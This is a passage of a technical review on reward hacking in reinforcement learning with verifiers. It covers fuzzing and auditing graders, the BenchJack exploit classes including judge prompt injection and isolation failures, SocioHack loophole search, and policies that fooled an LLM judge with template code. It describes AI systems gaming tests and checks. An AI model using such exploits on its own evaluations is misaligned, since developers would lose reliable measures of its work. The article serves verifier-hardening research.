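The original checker, which accepted shortcuts as well as genuine solutions, would have ranked these models very differently. It would have given GPT-5 nano about 77 percent on the hard puzzles and GPT-5 about 50 percent.

To test whether the weak checker causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps. One copy got its reward from the original checker and the other from the renaming check. In the run with the original checker, the two checkers' scores began to differ around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The gap stayed near zero in the other run. This is good evidence that a weak checker can cause the shortcuts, although it comes from one run per checker and one family of puzzles.

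Their broader claim that shortcuts are specific to RLVR-trained models is less well supported. None of the models without RLVR produced any, but neither did the two OLMo-3 models, which were trained with RLVR. The researchers also had to presume how the OpenAI models were trained.

Renaming detects only outputs that depend on names. In the two-train example, "a train goes east if it has no blue car" passes both checks even if the intended rule is about red cars. A complicated rule that happens to fit the listed trains would pass too. Once a developer adopts the renaming check as the verifier, the fuzzer can no longer use it as an oracle, because the verifier and the oracle would always agree.

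### Checking every case

The oracle can be exact when there are few possible inputs. A function with three yes/no inputs has only eight possible cases, so a program can compare the function with its specification on all of them. The same approach works for an access policy that covers a few users and a few files. However, each additional yes/no input doubles the number of cases, and 30 inputs give about a billion.

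An exact oracle can also accept a wrong answer if its specification is wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. A fuzzer with Lean as its oracle would count a valid proof of a badly translated statement as correct.

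### Language models as judges

When no program can decide whether an output is right, researchers often ask a language model. Recent studies suggest that these judges reject too much correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested 12 current models on pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs, with labels confirmed by simulation. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five models judge whether programs met written requirements without running the code. Wrong rejections were often more common than wrong acceptances, and more elaborate prompts made them worse.

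A judge that rejects correct outputs can give a fuzzer many false alarms, because most of the outputs the verifier accepts may be correct. Suppose the verifier accepts 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and the judge catches 96.5 percent of the wrong ones, or about 19. If the judge also rejects 2 percent of the 980 correct outputs, it adds about 20 false alarms, and about half of its reports are right. If it rejects 59 percent of them, it adds about 578 false alarms, and only about 3 percent of its reports are right.

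Other judges accept too many wrong answers. *Gaia2* tested a language model that judged each run from the success criteria and a complete list of the agent's actions. Measured against human labels for 450 runs, its precision was 0.53, so almost half of the runs it accepted were failures. The benchmark's actual verifier had a precision of 0.99. It uses the same language model, but only for narrow questions such as whether two messages are equivalent, and uses exact checks for the rest.

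Human review can measure a judge's errors, but only on the cases the reviewers read. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the programs that their automatic methods had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as judge made one false alarm and missed none of the known cases of misbehaviour. But there were only 12 known cases in total, and the judge could have missed others among the programs that nobody reviewed.

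Adding more judges helps less when they make similar mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that the mistakes of nine leading models were so similar that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### The right number in the wrong format

Suppose the submitted answer to "What is 17 + 25?" is "The sum comes to 42." A lenient checker accepts it because it contains the right number, while a strict checker rejects it because it lacks the text "Final answer: 42". The fuzzer detects the disagreement, but whether it has found a false acceptance depends on the task's contract, which defines what the output has to contain to count as a solution.

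An output without the marker fails the task if another program will read the answer and needs the marker. If the developers added the marker only to help the checker find the number, the output is correct and the strict checker is wrong to reject it.

Ray ran into this case with an open-source checker called math-verify. Of 100 test outputs, Ray had labelled 40 correct and 60 incorrect. The checker accepted the 40 correct ones and 10 others that stated the right number in prose without the required format. A stricter checker accepted only the 40. The error rates depend entirely on how the contract treats those 10 outputs:

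| | Format is part of the task | Only the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient checker, false acceptances | 10 of 60 | 0 of 50 |
| Lenient checker, false rejections | 0 of 40 | 0 of 50 |
| Strict checker, false acceptances | 0 of 60 | 0 of 50 |
| Strict checker, false rejections | 0 of 40 | 10 of 50 |

Xin avoids the dispute by counting such cases separately, as ambiguities in the contract. Similarly, when a task description only hints at a requirement, Yao and colleagues report a defect in the description instead of rejecting the solution. Developers who fuzz a verifier need to decide what the contract requires before the search, or most of the exploits they find may be disputes about formatting.

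### How much the oracle changes the count

Two audits of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, produced very different results. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5 percent of the passing solutions. The code audit checked 1,344 passing patches from the benchmark's leading models and found that 542, about 40 percent, behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement. Two language models both judged 47 of these to be wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12, or 0.9 percent of all the patches checked.

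The audits covered different models and attempts, so their figures are not directly comparable. The code audit reports its figure as a lower bound, and 15 of the 47 cases remained unclear. Even so, the count within that audit fell by a factor of 45 as the standard of proof rose, and no person labelled any of the cases.

A fuzzer can make an oracle's errors more frequent. If it saves and mutates every output on which the verifier and the oracle disagree, it pursues correct outputs that the oracle wrongly rejects as much as real exploits. For instance, if the oracle can't parse "42.0", the fuzzer would collect variations of that answer.

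Missed exploits are harder to notice because they leave no disagreement to inspect. If a stricter maths checker shares the rule that allows percentages within 5 of the key, both checkers accept "Final answer: 40%" and the fuzzer reports nothing. Additional tests can also miss an exploit when a submission interferes with grading. If the submission has replaced the timing function, a hidden speed test running in the same process gets the same false time.

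## What have searches before training found in verifiers?

Searches run before training have found false acceptances in almost every benchmark that researchers have audited this way. The searches differ mainly in how they produce wrong outputs. Some fill in templates, some damage a correct solution, some ask a language model to cheat, and some let an AI agent read the grading code and plan an attack. The number of false acceptances found also varies widely, often for reasons that have little to do with the verifier.

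### Templates aimed at planted bugs

Ray planted bugs in three small verifiers and tested whether a fuzzer would expose them. One verifier checks arithmetic answers, one checks tool calls written in JSON (a text format for structured data), and one runs short Python functions against tests. The workflow has five stages:

1. Write seed tasks, each with a prompt, a correct answer and the details the verifier needs.
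2. Generate outputs from templates, with a group of templates for each kind of mistake, and label every output as correct or incorrect.
3. Run each output through the buggy verifier and a stricter one.
4. Save one record for every verdict.
5. Calculate all rates from the saved records.

Ray repeated the test on ten random samples of outputs. The average results were:

| Verifier | Outputs per sample | Incorrect outputs | False-acceptance rate, buggy | False-acceptance rate, strict |
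|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 200 | 120 | 0.832 | 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 500 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 100 | 0.557 | 0 |

These rates depend on the mix of templates, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary verifier errs. Ray chose the bugs, wrote templates that trigger them and wrote the strict verifiers, so the contrast between the last two columns is unsurprising. The JSON and code samples contain no correct outputs, so a strict verifier that rejected everything would also get zero on them.

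The repairs are more informative. Ray added them one at a time, kept the earlier ones in place, and counted the wrong outputs that still passed:

| Verifier | Wrong outputs | Accepted at the start | Accepted after each added repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 100 | final-answer marker 28, contradiction check 28, tighter number comparison 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 500 | 437 | tool name 374, argument values 187, extra fields 124, duplicate fields 62, exact JSON object 0 |
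| Code | 100 | 55 | return values instead of printed text 26, hidden tests 0, function name 0, time limit 0 |

The contradiction check removed no false acceptances, but it may still be useful. It came after the marker requirement, and an answer such as "42 looks too high, so the answer is 40" already fails because it has no marker. The contradiction check might have removed some false acceptances if it had come earlier. So might the function-name check and the time limit, which Ray added when there were none left to remove.

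Ray also measured how quickly a search finds an exploit when the reward is its only feedback. Two queries were enough in 94 of 100 trials on the maths verifier and 98 of 100 on the JSON verifier, and four were enough in every trial. This is probably mainly because the template pool contains so many exploits. If the JSON pool resembles the fuzzing samples, where 86.9 percent of outputs are exploits, two random draws would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.131², or about 0.98, so blind guessing would have done as well as the search. By comparison, the language model that Lyu and colleagues sampled produced a known exploit pattern about once in 10,000 answers.

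Ray's two small optimisers, template search and a policy with one adjustable number per template, produced similar reward-correctness gaps. This gap is the average reward minus the share of outputs that the strict verifier accepts. With the buggy verifiers, template search reached a gap of 0.812 on maths and 0.850 on JSON, and the policy reached 0.803 and 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap on both tasks. Both optimisers, then, amplify a bug that the pool already exposes. This is weak evidence about real training, because the bugs were planted and Ray trained no neural policy.

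### Checkers without planted bugs

Ray also ran some of the outputs through three existing open-source checkers. The first, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 outputs labelled incorrect, all of them the disputes about format described earlier. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100 outputs in the full set. The third, jsonschema, checks whether JSON data has the required structure. It accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, which looks like a perfect score, except that it failed to parse all 80. It never got as far as comparing a tool call with the required structure, so the zero is no evidence that it can reject a wrong one. (Ray calls the share of outputs that a checker can parse its "coverage". This has nothing to do with code coverage.)

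Xin makes the same distinction between rejecting an answer and failing to give a verdict. One of the four maths checkers in Xin's audit gave no verdict on 12.7 percent of the correct answers it should have handled, and accepted all the other correct answers. It gave no verdict on any answer written as a set. If Xin had counted failures as rejections, this checker would have appeared to reject every wrong set correctly.

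Nobody had planted bugs in these checkers, so Xin's results give a better idea of what templates find in practice. The clearest source of false acceptances was the checker that accepts answers off by one once the key reaches 10,000. It accepted 16 percent of off-by-one answers overall, but this figure depends entirely on how many keys in the sample are that large. False rejections were much more common. In math-verify's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of wrongly rejected answers, and a full stop at the end could be enough to cause a rejection.

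### Wrong patches written by a language model

A language model can write a plausible wrong fix for a bug in a large software project, which a simple template is unlikely to do. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He gave the model the bug description, the tests that a fix should make pass, and the first 30 lines of the developers' patch, and told it not to write that fix. For each task, the model wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Of 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 different tasks.

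The first version of the audit, from June 2026, therefore reported that 14 of the 49 tasks, or 28.6 percent, accept a wrong patch. Rajan later compared the passing patches with the developers' fix, first by their text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the developers' fix, in one case with a trivial edit, so the corrected figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4 percent.

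This figure also changes with the attacker and with the definition of a wrong patch. The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, are averages over three runs:

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch behaves differently from the fix | Tasks where it differs on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the 30 lines | 32.0% | 10.2% |

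Every row uses the same tests, so the rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. The right-hand column is safer evidence of error, since valid patches may differ elsewhere. The last row is closest to a policy in training, which would not see the developers' fix. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks built for training. The attacker passed the tests on 4 of the 16 usable tasks. On two of those four, its description of what it was doing matched the developers' change, so its solution may have been correct, but the run had not saved enough of the code to check. Between two and four tasks therefore accepted a wrong solution.

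Wrong patches can also help improve tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first wrote tests for code that the existing SWE-bench Verified tests had missed, then generated plausible wrong patches to find the remaining gaps. They strengthened the tests for 50.2 percent of the 500 tasks. The stronger tests rejected 19.8 percent of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The gaps found through untested code and deliberate attacks had evidently been letting agents' submissions pass too.

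### Do agents pass the flawed tasks more often?

If weak tests inflate scores, agents should do better on the tasks that have them. The June version of Rajan's audit seemed to confirm this. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 flagged tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty, and 123 of the submissions did better on the flagged tasks.

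But all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks happened to be easy, nearly every submission would show the gap, and adding more submissions would not rule that out. Rajan's later version therefore drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty. About 8 percent of them had a gap of at least 14.1 points. For the 11 tasks that survived the check against the developers' fix, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, and a quarter of the random sets matched it.

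The 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run have a much larger gap, 28.6 points, which at most one of the 2,000 random sets reached. But task difficulty could also explain this gap, because the attacker can only exploit a task if it can write a patch that passes, and tasks that are easy for one model to pass are probably easy for others. When Rajan also matched the random sets on whether the attacker could pass each task, about 9 percent of them had a gap at least as large. Pooling three attacker runs gives a somewhat clearer difference (p = 0.014). This is still a correlation, so it can't establish that any particular submission passed because of a flaw in the tests.

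### Tests meant to block the exploits

Rajan also tried to repair 11 of the tasks automatically. A language model wrote new tests to block each exploit, and a filter discarded any that failed when run on the developers' patch. It discarded 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

Another language model then judged whether the surviving tests blocked the exploits. According to this judge, the gate would have left 3 of the 11 tasks repaired without retries, and giving the test writer further rounds after a failure raised this to 9. Rajan then cast doubt on this apparent gain from feedback by running the tests on the exploits themselves. Seven of the tasks that the judge had called repaired had a confirmed exploit, and only one of those seven was actually repaired.

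Rajan's current method no longer uses the judge's verdict. It runs each new test and accepts it only if the reference solution passes and the wrong one fails. It produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of an open coding agent. It is therefore practical to block a known wrong solution in most cases, although a different one may still get through.

### Correct solutions with something missing

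A search can start from a correct solution and break it, which requires no attacker. Zhang, Bai and colleagues did this in *Veritas* (2026) to find out which benchmark verdicts they could trust. One of their targets was τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests by talking to the customer and changing a database. For each task, they took the reference sequence of actions and either removed one step or changed one value to a neighbouring one.

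Of the 146 tasks, 89 had verifiers that rejected every broken version and accepted the harmless variations. Another 33 had verifiers that accepted at least one broken version and caught only 53 percent of the broken versions on average. On the remaining 24 tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, so comparing databases can't distinguish it from doing nothing. Twenty-three of those tasks had no other check, so an agent that did nothing got full marks.

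On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the developers' patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch got full marks. Rajan attacked the same benchmark with patches written by Sonnet 5.5 and confirmed exploits on only 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan's count is lower partly because it includes only patches that failed an additional test that the reference solution passed, whereas Zhang and colleagues treated any patch with a missing block as incomplete. The methods also differed in number of attempts, since the deletion method tries every block while Rajan's attacker had one attempt with the tests visible and one without.

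The same contrast appears in the scientific tasks where Rajan found five faulty graders by corrupting the reference outputs. The one-shot attacks missed all five, and an AI agent with an hour per task scored zero on the four it finished. As Rajan points out, attackers look for shortcuts, while corrupted outputs reveal tolerances that are too loose and fields the grader never reads.

### Agents that read the grading code

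The searches so far vary the output and see what the verifier does. BenchJack, a system by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, starts from the grading code instead. It directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent finds the scoring code, the task files and every point where a submission can influence the evaluator.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the benchmark against a list of eight flaw classes and records where each flaw is and which tasks it affects.
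3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that tries to score as high as possible without doing the tasks, runs it and improves it.

The agent has to use the benchmark's official entry point, and it may not change the benchmark beforehand. The exploit can rely only on information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation. Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from past incidents:

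| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator executes content that the agent controls |
| Judge prompt injection | Text in the output can influence a language-model judge |
| Weak string matching | The comparison is loose enough for wrong answers to pass |
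| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or tests the wrong property |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

Weak string matching and logic gaps are weak checks in the sense used earlier. Most of the other classes allow interference, and shipped answers allow the copying described earlier.

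Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and built a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine benchmarks, the exploit got credit for about 90 percent of the tasks or more. On the tenth, AgentBench, it got credit for 300 of 903. The high rates come mostly from a few flaws, such as isolation failures, that affect every task at once. Many of the other flaws affect only one task and hardly change the total.

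The ten exploits are stronger evidence than the 219 flaws, because BenchJack ran the exploits but did not have to demonstrate each flaw separately. A list of suspected flaws can shrink considerably when checked. Zhang and colleagues had their own agent read the source code of the graders for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark, and it reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each report, and only 158 survived. Most of the rejected reports described real code but treated intended behaviour as a defect or exaggerated a defect's severity.

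Zhang and colleagues then built counterexamples for 70 of the surviving reports and ran them. They confirmed 36 reports and refuted 2, and one counterexample failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not get full marks in their environment. Of the 82 tasks, 27 had a defect confirmed this way, or 62 if unconfirmed reports also count. The true number is probably in between.

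### What happened after the benchmarks were patched

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones:

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before | Tasks exploited after one round of patches |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
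| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

A developer who only reran the old exploits would have concluded that nearly all ten benchmarks were fixed. Wang and colleagues found that patches held best when the evaluator's evidence came from a process or machine outside the agent's control. When the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, the agent could usually find another way to alter the result. Isolation alone wasn't enough for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, because the agent could still reconstruct the private answers from public data after the patch moved them out of its reach.

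The researchers continued with the four benchmarks at the top of the table because the first patches had worked well there. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10 percent of the tasks on each of them, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. Because of how the four were chosen, the result can't be generalized to the other six. A stronger attacker than BenchJack may also still find exploits in WebArena and OSWorld.

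### What each search can reach

Each method needs something different to work with, and this largely determines which flaws it can find:

| Search | What it needs | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | A list of likely mistakes | Parsing and matching errors in short, structured outputs | Mistakes that nobody thought to list |
| Broken reference solutions | A correct solution | Loose tolerances and requirements that nobody checks | Shortcuts unlike the reference, and interference |
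| Wrong solutions by a language model | A capable model and a reliable oracle | Shortcuts specific to one task | Flaws beyond the model's ability or number of attempts |
| Agent that reads the code | The grading code and a way to run it | Isolation failures and other flaws shared by many tasks | Errors with no visible cause in the code |

The methods can give very different exploit rates for the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 or 29 of 49 tasks per run, mostly through weak tests, while BenchJack exploited all 500 by interfering with grading.

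Reading the code can also help an attacker exploit weak checks. Rajan's attacker succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a later version of one of BenchJack's targets, and both times it had read the verifier first. Rajan also asked for attacks on the evaluation harness, and all failed except one on a proof checker. The low success rate on Terminal-Bench may mean that the newer version is better protected, or that one attempt per task is too few to match BenchJack's repeated refinement, but the two studies don't show which.

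Reading the code of a verifier that is itself a language model reveals little about how it will judge. Zhang and colleagues instead tested the judge used by MCP-Atlas, a 500-task benchmark of tool use. When they gave the judge the same answer to a task twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5 percent, but on 40 tasks it accepted numbers off by 6 percent.

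Training can still expose problems that all of these searches miss. Before training *Avalon-M1* (2026) with reinforcement learning, its developers audited their environments, but they still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Those fixes include repairs to broken tasks as well as exploits. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that hardening before training tests an environment only against the initial policy and misses flaws that appear after tens of training updates. This criticism applies less to BenchJack and Rajan's audit, because their attackers are separate models that may be more capable than the policy.

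## Which finds more exploits, reinforcement learning or other search?

A fair comparison gives every search the same budget and counts exploits the same way. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Reinforcement learning (RL) found the most loopholes in real regulations, but simpler searches matched or beat it on invented ones.

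### The SocioHack experiment

Each SocioHack environment gives a language model some rules, a role and a scoring scheme. One environment rewards an airline passenger for reaching a destination as cheaply as possible. The model writes a plan in ordinary English, and the search looks for plans that score highly without breaking the rules.

The 32 historical environments reconstruct real regulations as they stood before their known loopholes were closed. The 20 synthetic environments contain planted loopholes. The last 20, called fictional, move the synthetic ones to invented settings, such as a magical academy, so that the model can't rely on memorized facts about real institutions.

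A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the plan's consequences. It translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from a hidden description and adds up the points.

In the RL version, the model writes six plans per iteration. A plan that breaks a rule gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus a number between 0 and 1 for its rank in the group. Dr. GRPO then updates the model's weights. For each successful plan, Gemini also writes a patch, which is a new rule against the trick. The next prompt includes the patch, so the model has to keep finding new tricks. Ten iterations use a budget of 60 rollouts.

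Three other searches used the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the same number of rollouts, but left its weights alone:

- **Best-of-N sampling** writes all its plans from the original prompt and never sees a patch.
- **Iterative prompting** sees the growing list of patches, as RL does.
- **Evolutionary search** starts from a population of best-of-N plans, asks a language model to combine two good ones and alter the result, and keeps the highest scorers.

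The main measure is recall. Each environment has a list of known patches, which for the historical ones are the amendments that closed the real loopholes. Recall is the share of these patches for which the search found at least one plan exploiting the same loophole, averaged over environments:

| Search | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
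| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| RL | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

The airline environment has ten known patches. If the other historical environments do too, RL matched 196 of 320 patches and best-of-N matched 172.

Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs, but a side experiment gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. They retrained on three historical environments under 13 different settings, and recall in each environment typically varied by about 0.1. If repeat runs vary by the same amount, the gap between two methods has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points over 32 environments and 3.2 points over 20. By this estimate, RL's 7.5-point lead on historical rules and its 8.5-point deficit on fictional ones are both probably real, while the 0.4-point difference on synthetic rules is too small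 to distinguish from noise.

### Why the lead disappears on planted loopholes

Liu and colleagues attribute RL's lead to its weight updates. They argue that best-of-N and iterative prompting stay close to what the original model would write, while weight updates move the model towards new weaknesses. They say the lead disappears on planted loopholes because each of those environments has a single main flaw, so little is left to discover once a search has found it.

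This explains why the methods might find equally many exploits, but not why RL finds fewer. On the fictional rules, best-of-N kept finding new matches. Its recall was 54.3 percent after its first five strategies, 56.4 percent after ten and 60.6 percent by the end. RL's recall rose from 50.6 to 52.1 percent and then levelled off. RL may have narrowed its search too early, as the policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments did when one exploit crowded out the rest.

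Weight updates may not explain all of RL's lead on historical rules either. RL and iterative prompting start with the same model and prompt, but the first strategy RL found matched 44.4 percent of the known patches, compared with 31.9 percent for iterative prompting. When RL found that strategy in the first iteration, it had not yet updated any weights. The gap did grow later, from 12.5 to 18.4 percentage points.

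Memory is another possible explanation. The historical loopholes are public, so the model has probably read about many of them, and RL may be good at drawing out this knowledge. One experiment suggests that RL also teaches the model something more general. After training on historical rules only, the best saved version of the model beat direct RL on both planted sets by more than 15 points. That would put it ahead of every search in the table, but the model had used extra rollouts on the historical rules, and Liu and colleagues chose this version from several.

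The choice of model mattered almost as much as the choice of search method. With four other models, RL's recall on historical rules was 46 to 52 percent, lower than best-of-N's with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### How far to trust the simulator and the judge

Because a language model computes the rewards, RL could have learned to exploit quirks of the simulator instead of loopholes in the rules. Liu and colleagues asked human annotators whether the simulator had interpreted the plans correctly, and 89.8 percent of the labels were "yes". They also showed the policy's model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. They take this low accuracy as evidence that the plans target the rules, but the evidence is weak because GRPO reinforces whatever scored well, whether or not the model can predict the score.

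Gemini also judged which plans matched which patches. It agreed with the human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, so its errors are probably too few to create the gaps in the table unless they favour one method. A bigger problem is that a single plan can raise recall by mentioning many tricks, which is not the same as finding many outputs that each fool a verifier. One airline plan alone matched nine of the ten known patches. It combined hidden-city tickets (booking a cheaper flight that continues past the real destination and getting off at the stopover), hand luggage only, a comparison of fuel surcharges and other tricks.

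The novelty measure has a similar weakness. It is the share of plans that match no known patch after near-duplicates are removed. RL has the highest share on all three sets, but some unmatched plans may not exploit anything. On the historical set, Liu and colleagues count an unmatched plan against a method when computing precision but in its favour when computing novelty.

### What SocioHack implies for fuzzers

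Liu and colleagues did not test a fuzzer. The closest method they tested is evolutionary search, which saves and mutates plans but chooses which plans to save only by their scores. A coverage-guided fuzzer would also save a failed input if it reached new code. SocioHack's rules are written in English, so there is no code to instrument.

All four searches also get their proposals from a language model, so SocioHack compares ways of using feedback. A fuzzer and a policy attacking a Python checker would differ mainly in how they generate proposals and how much compute each attempt takes. Comparing them at an equal number of rollouts leaves out the difference in compute.

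The budget is also small. With 60 independent rollouts, a search has a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit only if the model produces it at least about once in 20 attempts. The results provide little evidence about exploits that appear once in 10,000 attempts. A fuzzer that uses little compute can make more attempts, which would matter much more for these rare exploits.

### RL against random search in a driving simulator

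Engineers who test self-driving software have used RL to look for failures. The software drives one car, and the RL agent controls the surroundings, such as another car, a pedestrian or the weather. The agent gets a reward when the software makes a mistake. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a framework of this kind that can use either tree search or policy-gradient RL to find failures.

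A 2023 study reported that an RL method called MORLOT found more safety violations than random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and found that the two methods had not counted collisions in the same way. MORLOT's runs used the simulator's collision sensors, while the random runs relied on measured distances, which missed many collisions. With the sensors on for both, the difference vanished. These are the average numbers of violations over 20 four-hour runs:

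| Route | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

MORLOT had learned very little. It stored what it learned in a table with one row per situation, and it described each situation with 19 variables, many of them continuous, such as speed and position. The same situation almost never came up twice, so the agent could rarely use what it had stored.

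Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network and gave the agent a single goal, causing a collision with the vehicle in front. This agent caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left turn. Its reward included a bonus for bringing the two vehicles close together, and on the left turn it learned to exploit this reward by earning the bonus without causing a crash.

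Without such bonuses, an agent rewarded only when a failure occurs may never find one. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports that Go-Explore found failures in such scenarios that other RL techniques could not solve. Go-Explore saves the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer does with its seeds. Saving partial progress can evidently help RL as well as fuzzing.

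### Evolutionary search exploits its evaluators too

A search can produce reward exploits without training a model, by keeping whatever scores well. GenProg, a program-repair system from 2009, evolved patches for faulty programs and selected for those that passed more tests. In 2015, other researchers re-examined its patches and found that most had simply deleted functionality that the tests did not check.

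Newer systems use language models to write the mutations. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented an evolutionary system for writing fast code for graphics processors. After users questioned some of the speedups, the company acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns customers about the same risk with AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to evolve programs. AlphaEvolve may get artificially high scores through unusual floating-point values or leaked test data. The guide recommends testing the winning programs on held-out data, hiding the scoring code from the language model and checking that nothing outside the editable section has changed. It also recommends running each program twice on the same input to catch programs that exploit randomness, and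 treating a run that finishes in microseconds as a sign of a hard-coded answer.

Google Cloud suggests making penalties much larger when a search ignores soft constraints. In SocioHack, Liu and colleagues raised the penalties for bad outcomes to 20 times their normal size. RL took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones, which gives some reason to doubt that larger penalties would be enough. Google's penalties are slightly different, however, because they apply to the violation itself rather than to bad outcomes.

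These cases suggest that a developer could run evolutionary search on a verifier before training a policy against it, and expect to find some of the same kinds of exploit that the policy would find. Ray's two small optimisers, one evolutionary and one trained, also produced similar results, although both chose from the same short list of templates.

### Could another search have found the Gaia2 exploit?

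The policy that fooled the Gaia2 verifier during training did so on search tasks, such as finding the city where most of a user's friends live. It replied with long strings of nested template code, full of conditions and counters, that never stated an answer. Only the agent's final message counts on these tasks, so one lenient judgement by the verifier's language model was enough to earn the reward.

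The developers had tested the verifier by altering correct actions. Small changes to "Most of your friends live in Berlin" are very unlikely to produce pages of template code, so a mutation fuzzer starting from that answer would probably have missed the exploit too. A grammar-based fuzzer could easily generate such code, but only if someone thought to give it a grammar for template languages.

Evolutionary search with a language model seems more promising. *Gaia2* reports that the code grew more complex, which suggests that the judge accepted complicated strings more often than simple ones. If so, a search that kept and extended the most successful strings could have developed similar code. A language model told to confuse the judge might have written such a string without any evolution.

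The oracle would have been unusually easy to build because search tasks have short answers that are simple to check. A fuzzer could submit messages that leave out the correct city and report any that pass. This would plausibly work, but nobody appears to have tried it on the original verifier. Having to query a judge model would also remove much of the fuzzer's cost advantage.

### Asking a model to cheat

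A developer can also tell a language model to look for exploits and, whenever it uses one, to write "CHEAT" with an explanation. The developer then searches the outputs for that word, checks the exploits and repairs the verifier before the real training run. The model can look for exploits with or without RL. RL makes the search more persistent because training reinforces the exploits that work, and the developer can add a bonus for each genuine exploit.

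The labelling method has been tried only informally, and it succeeded in one environment. A model can label only the exploits it recognises. For example, a policy that gradually learns to flatter a judge may never reason about doing so, and would then have nothing to report.

There is better evidence that prompting finds exploits without RL. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three leading models looked for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks without access to the verifiers' code. They passed the verifier 4,848 times, and a language-model judge classified 75 percent of these passes as hacks. The hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. People checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no false alarms.

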